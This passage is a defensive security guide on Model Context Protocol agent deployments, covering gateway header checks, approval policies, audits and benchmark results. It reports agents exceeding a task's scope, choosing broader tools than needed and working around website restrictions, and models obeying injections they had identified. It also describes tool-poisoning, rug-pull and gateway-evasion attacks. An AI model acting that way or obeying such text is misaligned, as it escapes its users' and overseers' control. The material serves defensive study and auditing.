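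### Checking calls by their headers

Since the July 2026 revision, a gateway can check a request's method and tool name in the headers instead of reading the body. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a call to `submit_claim` must give the method, `tools/call`, in a header named `Mcp-Method` and the tool's name in another named `Mcp-Name`. A third header, `MCP-Protocol-Version`, gives the revision in use.

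These headers let standard network equipment block calls to forbidden tools, limit how often agents call expensive ones, and record which tools agents use. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* recommends all three. Tigera sells network security software, but these uses follow directly from the specification.

The headers are useful for this only if they match the body. Without a check, a compromised host could send `list_claims` in the header and `delete_claim` in the body. The gateway would read the header and let the request through, and the finance server would act on the body and delete the claim. Any server that processes the body must therefore compare the two and reject a mismatch with a 400 error.

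The gateway therefore depends on the server to make this comparison. A company can test a server by sending it a harmless request with mismatched names. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that the rule covers only requests that use the new revision, so a gateway that accepts older requests still has to read their bodies. Clients encode names that contain characters headers can't hold. The gateway must decode these names before applying its rules, or a blocklist could miss a forbidden tool.

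A server can also have clients copy selected input values into headers, so a gateway could restrict calls by region or currency. The finance server can't do this with the `amount` field in its `submit_claim` tool, because the field has the type `number`, and only text, integers and true-or-false values can go into headers. If the developer marked the field for copying anyway, clients would have to drop the whole tool from their lists. If the developer changed the amount to whole pence, as an integer, the gateway could refuse any claim above 50,000 pence (£500).

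Headers don't contain the tool descriptions that a server sends back, so a gateway that reads only headers will let a poisoned description through and won't detect that an approved tool has changed.

### Advice from the US National Security Agency

The US National Security Agency (NSA) guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published on 20 May 2026, warns that people can often change an approved server's capabilities or data access without anyone approving the change.

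In one example, researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation, then switched to one that made the agent hand over the user's messages. An administrator who reviewed the server at installation would have found nothing wrong.

NSA recommends several measures for an organisation as a whole:

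- Choose servers that someone still maintains, review their code strictly, and list approved ones in an internal registry.
- Keep tools for public data apart from tools for sensitive data.
- Send outgoing connections through a proxy that permits only specified addresses and access methods.
- Keep an inventory of agents and tools, with their versions and known security problems.
- Log every tool call with its input values and the identities involved.
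- Scan the network regularly for servers that nobody authorised.

It is more cautious than gateway vendors about proxies that understand MCP. It considers these proxies immature and advises using them with care, especially for sensitive data. This advice predates the July revision, which introduced the new headers. The headers make it easier to block a tool by name, but they do little to help with the harder job of spotting malicious instructions in a tool's output.

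The guidance also recommends a locally run server for private data, to reduce the risk of leaks. But if each employee runs that server on a laptop, calls to it don't pass through a gateway, and a network scan can miss it because it may not accept network connections. A company can avoid both problems by running the server on its own machines and having hosts connect to it through the gateway. The data then stays inside the company, and administrators can still see and block calls.

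For agents in general, NSA refers readers to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre.

### Central and individual approval

The case for central approval is strongest for decisions that most employees can't make well, such as whether a server is well maintained or a scope is too broad. If 500 employees each connect to seven servers, individual consent means 3,500 consent pages, and the firm relies on employees to read them. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of accepting a malicious server, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 500 will accept it.

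Central approval also applies the same rules to everyone and, according to Model Context Protocol, produces a single audit trail for all the company's servers. When someone moves from finance to sales, changing her group in the identity provider can also change which servers her agent may use. The identity provider's trail records who obtained access to which server, but not what the agent did there, so the company still needs logs of individual calls.

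Posta and colleagues go further and call individual consent the wrong model for companies, even when the company has already approved the connection. They work for Okta and solo.io, which sell identity and gateway software. Their argument is persuasive for company data, since the company is entitled to decide who handles it. It is weaker when a work account also contains something personal, such as a message about an employee's health, because the employee knows about it and the administrator doesn't.

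An administrator who wrongly accepts a server can also expose 500 accounts, whereas an employee exposes only what her own account can reach. The administrator may approve twenty tools after looking closely at only two or three. A company can reduce these risks by starting with one team, granting few scopes and telling employees what it has connected. A short notice with a way to disconnect would restore some of the information and control that the consent page gave employees, without making each of them approve the same server.

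### A policy for a firm of 500 people

Suppose the firm wants its staff to use about 40 servers. It sorts them by the worst thing an agent could do with each one if it had the broadest scopes the firm would grant. The intervals below are a judgement, since NSA's guidance doesn't set any.

| Risk class | Which servers | Approver | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Public information only, with no power to change anything, such as the currency converter | An IT administrator | Every 12 months |
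| Medium | Internal data or changes that are easy to undo, such as a project tracker | A security analyst and the manager of the team that owns the data | Every 6 months |
| High | Payments, personal or customer data, deletion, publishing or control of live systems, such as the finance server | The head of security and the head of the department concerned | Every 3 months |

A local server starts in the high-risk class because it usually runs with all the rights of the employee's account. The firm can move it to a lower class if it confines the server to a container with limited access. The firm also classifies remote agents. The travel agent is high-risk because it can spend money.

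Every managed host loads only servers on the firm's allowlist, and remote calls go through a gateway. Agents may add low-risk servers from the allowlist by themselves, because an administrator has already approved each one. If an agent requests anything else, the host blocks it and the employee can send a request to IT. The firm turns off personal connectors where the host allows it, and blocks their addresses on the network where it doesn't.

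The heads of security and finance read the finance server's full tool list, fetched with the broadest token. They give all staff `claims:read` and `claims:write`, but reserve `claims:approve` for the finance team. The firm uses EMA, turns off individual sign-in for this server and asks the supplier to limit token lifetimes to one hour. Employees get a message explaining what their assistants can now do. They still have to confirm every claim in the host.

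The firm also requires the host to get the employee's approval before each call to a server outside the company whenever the session includes a high-risk server. If she needs to convert the price of her Swiss ticket, the approval prompt shows her that the assistant will send only "42.50 CHF" to the converter.

If 20 of the servers are low-risk, 14 medium and six high, the schedule requires 20 + 28 + 24 = 72 reviews a year, or about six a month. A change to a tool's definition, a new owner or a security warning brings the next review forward. At each review, the approver compares the current tools with the approved copy, removes unused scopes, and confirms that someone in the firm still needs the server. If the approvers of a high-risk server miss a review, the gateway blocks the server until they complete it.

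## Testing what an agent can add by itself

What an agent can add by itself depends on each host's settings, on tokens stored months ago and on folders somebody once trusted, so a written policy does not show it. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes a person's approval at the host as the main defence against harmful agent actions, and often the only one. An audit can identify which additions are never sent to that person for approval.

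### An audit in five steps

The auditor needs a harmless test server that logs every request it receives. The server can have a single tool that returns a fixed word. The auditor uses the same host, account and settings as the staff, and tests interactive sessions and scripted runs separately because they can behave differently. Claude Code, for example, prompts the user about a project's servers only in interactive sessions.

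1. List every standing approval. These include saved "always allow" rules, trusted folders, enabled plugins, connected catalogues, stored tokens, servers that an administrator has authorised for everyone, and settings that let agents recruit other agents.
2. Write down what each approval makes reachable: servers, tools, remote agents, and any scopes the client could get without a new consent page. If nobody can know, as with a remote agent's tools, write "unknown", not zero.
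3. Try one harmless addition by each route. Put the test server in a private copy of the catalogue, then in a project file, and so on. Each time, give the agent an ordinary task that needs the test tool.
4. Record whether the host asked a person, what the prompt showed and whether a request reached the test server.
5. Revoke the approval and try again in the same session, in a new session, and by sending the old token straight to the server.

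The server's log matters because an agent's own account of its actions may be wrong. The auditor should also confirm that the agent can use the test server when someone adds it by hand. Otherwise, an agent that failed to find the server would look like one that the host had stopped.

One try per route is enough when ordinary code makes the decision. When a second model reviews the agent's calls, the same request may get different answers, so each route needs repeated tries. If the host asks a person in all 20 tries, up to 14% of such additions could still go through without a prompt, at the 95% confidence level.

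Suppose the firm of 500 people audits the employee's assistant before its new policy takes effect. These results are invented:

| Route | Did the host ask anyone? | After revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue server with no sign-in | No | The agent could add nothing new, but the test server stayed available until the session ended |
| Catalogue server with a stored sign-in | No | The old access token worked for another 40 minutes |
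| Project file in a trusted folder | No | The server did not start in the next session |
| Remote agent from a registry | Yes, with its name and address | The remote agent refused new tasks but finished the one it had started |

Three of the four routes bypassed the employee. Only one revocation stopped everything immediately; after the others, something kept running for a while or was still running in the next session. An auditor who checked only the settings screen would have missed the 40-minute wait.

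### A worked count

The next step is to work out how much those three routes expose. All the numbers in this example are invented too.

The employee once chose "always allow" for the tool that adds servers from a catalogue like Docker's. The catalogue has 300 servers, and 120 of them need no credentials. These average 10 tools each, so her agent can add 1,200 tools without another approval prompt. The other 180 servers need a sign-in, but she has already signed in to five of them and the host kept the tokens, so the agent can add their 50 tools too. She also trusts her `projects` folder, where project files list 15 servers with 150 tools, though eight of those servers are already counted among the catalogue's 120.

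Adding up the three approvals gives 1,400 tools, but this counts eight servers twice. The agent can actually add 120 + 5 + 7 = 132 servers, with 1,320 tools. Here is what happens if she removes one approval and keeps the others:

| Approval removed | Servers still addable | Tools still addable | Reduction in tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 132 | 1,320 | 0 |
| "Always allow" for the catalogue | 15 | 150 | 1,170 |
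| The five stored sign-ins | 127 | 1,270 | 50 |
| Trust in the `projects` folder | 125 | 1,250 | 70 |

Removing the catalogue approval also means the agent must ask before adding the five servers with stored sign-ins. The tokens still exist, so she should cancel them too.

The count covers tools the agent can add, but the host may still ask for approval before the agent calls one, so the auditor should count callable tools separately. The first count still matters because a poisoned tool description can do harm even if the agent never calls the tool.

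Ten tools per server is a reasonable guess. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) identified 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers, or about nine each. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found 2,766 tools on 195 running servers, or about 14 each. At 14 tools per server, the catalogue would have 1,680 tools instead of 1,200.

Many listed servers do not work. In Afsar's random sample, 48.8% completed MCP's opening exchange, 37.5% never started, and 13.3% failed because they lacked credentials. On a hand-picked list, 66.7% completed the exchange. Counting a catalogue's listings is therefore likely to overstate the number of working servers, and trying each server would give a more accurate count.

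### Why a count of tools does not measure harm

Trust in the `projects` folder may be the most urgent approval to remove, even though removing it takes away only 70 tools by the table's count. A project's local servers can run with all the rights of the employee's account, while many of the catalogue's tools might only look up weather or exchange rates.

One improvement is to separate tools that act from tools that only read. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, did this for public MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that help with reasoning, and those that change something outside the agent. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model on 81% of them.

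Stein found that 36% of the tools were action tools, meaning they can change something. At that rate, about 430 of the catalogue's 1,200 tools would be action tools. Weighted by downloads, the share of action tools rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. The download data cover only 3,854 of the servers and count each installation as a use of every tool on the server. They show that developers increasingly install servers with action tools, but not how often agents use those tools.

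Even action tools differ widely in how much they can do. Tools for open-ended environments, such as a web browser or a whole computer, made up 14% of the tools but 45% of downloads. A browser tool can pay, publish or delete on any website where the user is signed in, yet it counts as only one tool. High-stakes tools are also becoming more common. The number of public servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

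Broad tools can cause trouble even without an attacker. *FORTIS* (2026) tested whether models working on email, online shopping and file management tasks pick the least powerful option that will do the job. Frontier models often picked something broader than the task needed. So an agent with both a currency converter and a browser may well use the browser to convert currency.

The auditor should therefore record, beside each count, the worst action the approval permits and whether the approval completes the lethal trifecta. The folder would then rank first among the employee's three approvals, even though the catalogue has eight times as many tools.

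### How many public servers require credentials

In the worked count, the number of servers that need no credentials determines most of the result. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, measured this share on the public internet. They found 7,973 live remote servers through two search engines for internet-connected devices and tested each with MCP's opening exchange:

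| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was an internal customer database that its owner had left open by mistake, and anyone who connected could read more than 5,000 records.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found that 91.8% of 414 servers tested in July 2026 had no OAuth. That percentage includes servers that use API keys, so the comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%. The remaining gap may come from how each study found its servers, and the tools of a server that lets anyone in are easier to test. Padilla also counted 687 instances of tools that could run shell commands with no access controls.

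Servers also disappear quickly. Padilla confirmed 464 servers in one round of measurement, and 41.6% of them were gone three days later. An inventory of public servers therefore needs a date, and an agent that can search a live registry needs more frequent audits than one with a fixed list.

Whether a server requires a sign-in may depend more on where it runs than on how careful its developer is. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that no server hosted by Smithery allowed access without authentication, compared with 35% of servers hosted elsewhere. The 35% seems to rest on only seven open servers, so it is imprecise, but the difference is plausibly explained by the sign-in system Smithery puts in front of everything it hosts. A company that hosts its own servers could likewise require a sign-in by default.

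A server can require users to sign in and still be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Many of the flaws could expose private data or let an attacker take over an account. The auditor can count such a server as one that prompts the user, but shouldn't treat the prompt as proof of security.

### How models respond to poisoned tools

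If an agent adds a malicious server, the outcome depends partly on the model. Benchmarks test this by giving a model an ordinary task in an environment that contains an attack. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the attacker gets the result they wanted.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large test of poisoned tool descriptions, which used the tools of 45 real servers. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tests such descriptions again with newer models and real tool calls. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) adds attacks on the client and the network.

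| Benchmark | Models | Tests | Average success rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 model settings | 1,348 cases | 36.5% | Highest 72.8% (o1-mini) |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | 18 | 9,720 combinations | 22.9% | 0.4% (Claude Fable 5) to 49.7% (Amazon Nova Pro) |
| Birhan and colleagues | 9 | 3,375 trials | 64.4% | 44.3% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 81.6% (Grok 4.3) |

The three averages measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model issued the harmful call. Shaikh and Montaruli carried out the calls, with a secret planted in a file and a separate web server set up to log anything that arrived. In 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks, the secret reached that server. In another 487, the agent contacted the server without sending the secret. In most of the rest, the agent read the planted file or called one of the attacker's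 tools, which in the test sent nothing onward.

Newer models can be much harder to fool. In 2025 Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often more vulnerable, because they follow instructions better, and that no model refused more than 3% of the attacks. But by July 2026, attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against the newest Claude models that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, compared with 12% to 15% for older ones. Mistral's newer large model, however, did worse than its predecessor. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the prompt injection but carried out its instruction anyway.

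The software around the model added little protection. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the models through 11 toolkits for building agents and directly through OpenAI's programming interface. None of the toolkits deliberately checked tool descriptions, and attacks succeeded 23% to 26% of the time in nine of the 12 set-ups. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, mainly because it doesn't allow two tools to have the same name. The researchers also wrote a simple scanner for suspicious descriptions, which rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions.

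A safer model also can't stop an attack that never reaches it. One attack that Birhan and colleagues tested secretly redirects the client's connection to another service, and it succeeded with all nine models. That is one reason the average success rate they report is so high. Scanning the user's request and the text from tools cut the average success rate by about half across eight attacks, but did nothing against those that bypass the scanned text.

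*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks on WebMCP, a related system in which web pages offer tools to agents. Newer models resisted several kinds of misleading description better than older ones did, but two attacks that only required a tool to be present still worked 94% and 100% of the time. Against such attacks, removing the approval that lets the tool in is more dependable than upgrading the model.

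Benchmark scores can also be wrong. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) re-examined their own earlier experiment and found that the grading program had data on which runs contained poisoned text. It could therefore label the same permitted behaviour as harmless in a clean run and as an attack in a poisoned one. They changed 58 results from attacks to normal task completions, which left three real transfers of protected data and one case of unauthorised forwarding. They also found that the experiment's 10,200 runs were repeats of only 180 distinct requests.

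Benchmarks are most useful for comparing models under the same test. They don't predict how often a real agent will be fooled. Shaikh and Montaruli took their scenarios from published techniques, which may have been in the models' training data, so a new attack could succeed more often.

### Checking a whole sequence of calls

An agent can also exceed its authority through calls that are each permitted. Suppose a user asks for free meeting times, and the agent has standing access to her calendar, email and messages. It reads the calendar, searches her email for context, notices a conflict and messages a colleague to reschedule. The agent's permissions cover every call, but she asked only for a list of times. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this authorization drift.

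Their checker runs between the agent and its servers. Each session starts with a grant, which records who the user is and which resources, actions and purposes the task covers. Before each later call *e*, the checker tests four conditions:

*Consistent(e) = LocalAllow(e) ∧ ValidOrigin(e) ∧ ValidLineage(e) ∧ NoMorePermissive(e, B)*

The symbol ∧ means "and". In order, the conditions are:

- The ordinary permissions allow the call.
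- Every resource it uses comes from the grant or from the verified output of an accepted step.
- The call follows from an accepted step in the same session.
- It asks for no more than *B*, the authority left after that step.

The first call has no earlier step, so the checker compares it directly with the grant. After each accepted call, *B* stays the same or shrinks. In the calendar example, the checker allows the first read and blocks the email search, so the agent never sends the message.

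Zhang and colleagues first tested the checker on 1,248 constructed sequences, including 1,008 that it was supposed to block. It blocked all 1,008, while the best simpler method, which combined a list of allowed tools with a history of resources used, missed 509. They derived the correct answers from the same rules that the checker enforces, so the result mainly shows that the code follows those rules.

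The second test is more informative. A language model wrote 300 plans without being told about the checker, and the researchers kept only the decisions whose correct answer was clear from the calls themselves. In this set, the checker blocked 207 of the 223 improper calls (92.8%) and none of the proper ones. The best simpler method blocked 68.8% of the improper calls. In a third test, with a real MCP file server, the checker stopped nine improper calls before they reached the server. The check itself took less than a millisecond in 99% of cases.

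This approach could also limit what an agent does with a server it has just added. The checker blocks any action missing from a list the operator has prepared, so the agent couldn't use a new server's tools until someone had classified them. But the checker takes the grant as given, so no call can exceed a grant that permits everything. The checker also rejects some legitimate work, such as a summary that combines two separately authorised reports.

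*SafeMCP* (2026) intervenes earlier, when the agent acquires a tool. It predicts which tools would lead to a dangerous state and restricts them. Its effectiveness depends on the quality of these predictions, whereas Zhang and colleagues' checker applies fixed rules.

### Access outside MCP and A2A

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers only actions that pass through the checker. Similarly, tests of MCP and A2A connections cover only actions that use those connections. An agent that can run shell commands and reach the internet can call a web service, download a program or upload a file without adding an MCP server or contacting a remote agent.

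Suppose the employee removes all three standing approvals, so the number of tools her agent can add without asking falls from 1,320 to zero. The agent can still run a command that fetches the exchange rate from a website, which is harmless, but a similar command could send a receipt to a stranger. If the agent can read a stored access token, it may also be able to submit a claim directly to the finance server, without the host's prompt for `submit_claim`.

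Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. An audit of only the approved routes would be a poor guide to what such an agent might do.

The list of standing approvals should therefore include saved rules for shell commands, browser access and network settings. Counting tools doesn't meaningfully measure what a broad rule allows, such as one for all `python` commands, so the auditor should record it as allowing whatever the user's account, the sandbox and the network permit.

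The auditor can test this access with the same harmless methods:

- Turn off every MCP server and remote agent, then ask the agent to read a test page on a domain that the firm owns but has not approved. The page's log shows whether the request arrived.
- Store a dummy key, valid only for a test service, where staff usually keep real ones. Give the agent a task that needs the service and see whether it finds and uses the key.
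- If the agent controls a browser, sign in to a test account and ask for a small change there. Record whether the host asks anyone first.

If these tests succeed without a prompt, changing the MCP settings won't help. The firm has to limit the network addresses the agent can reach, the files its account can open and the keys it can access, then repeat the tests. A blocked test page proves only that the agent can't reach that address. The sandbox may still permit a code-hosting site, where the agent can download programs and publish text, so the auditor has to check each permitted address, as with the servers in a catalogue.
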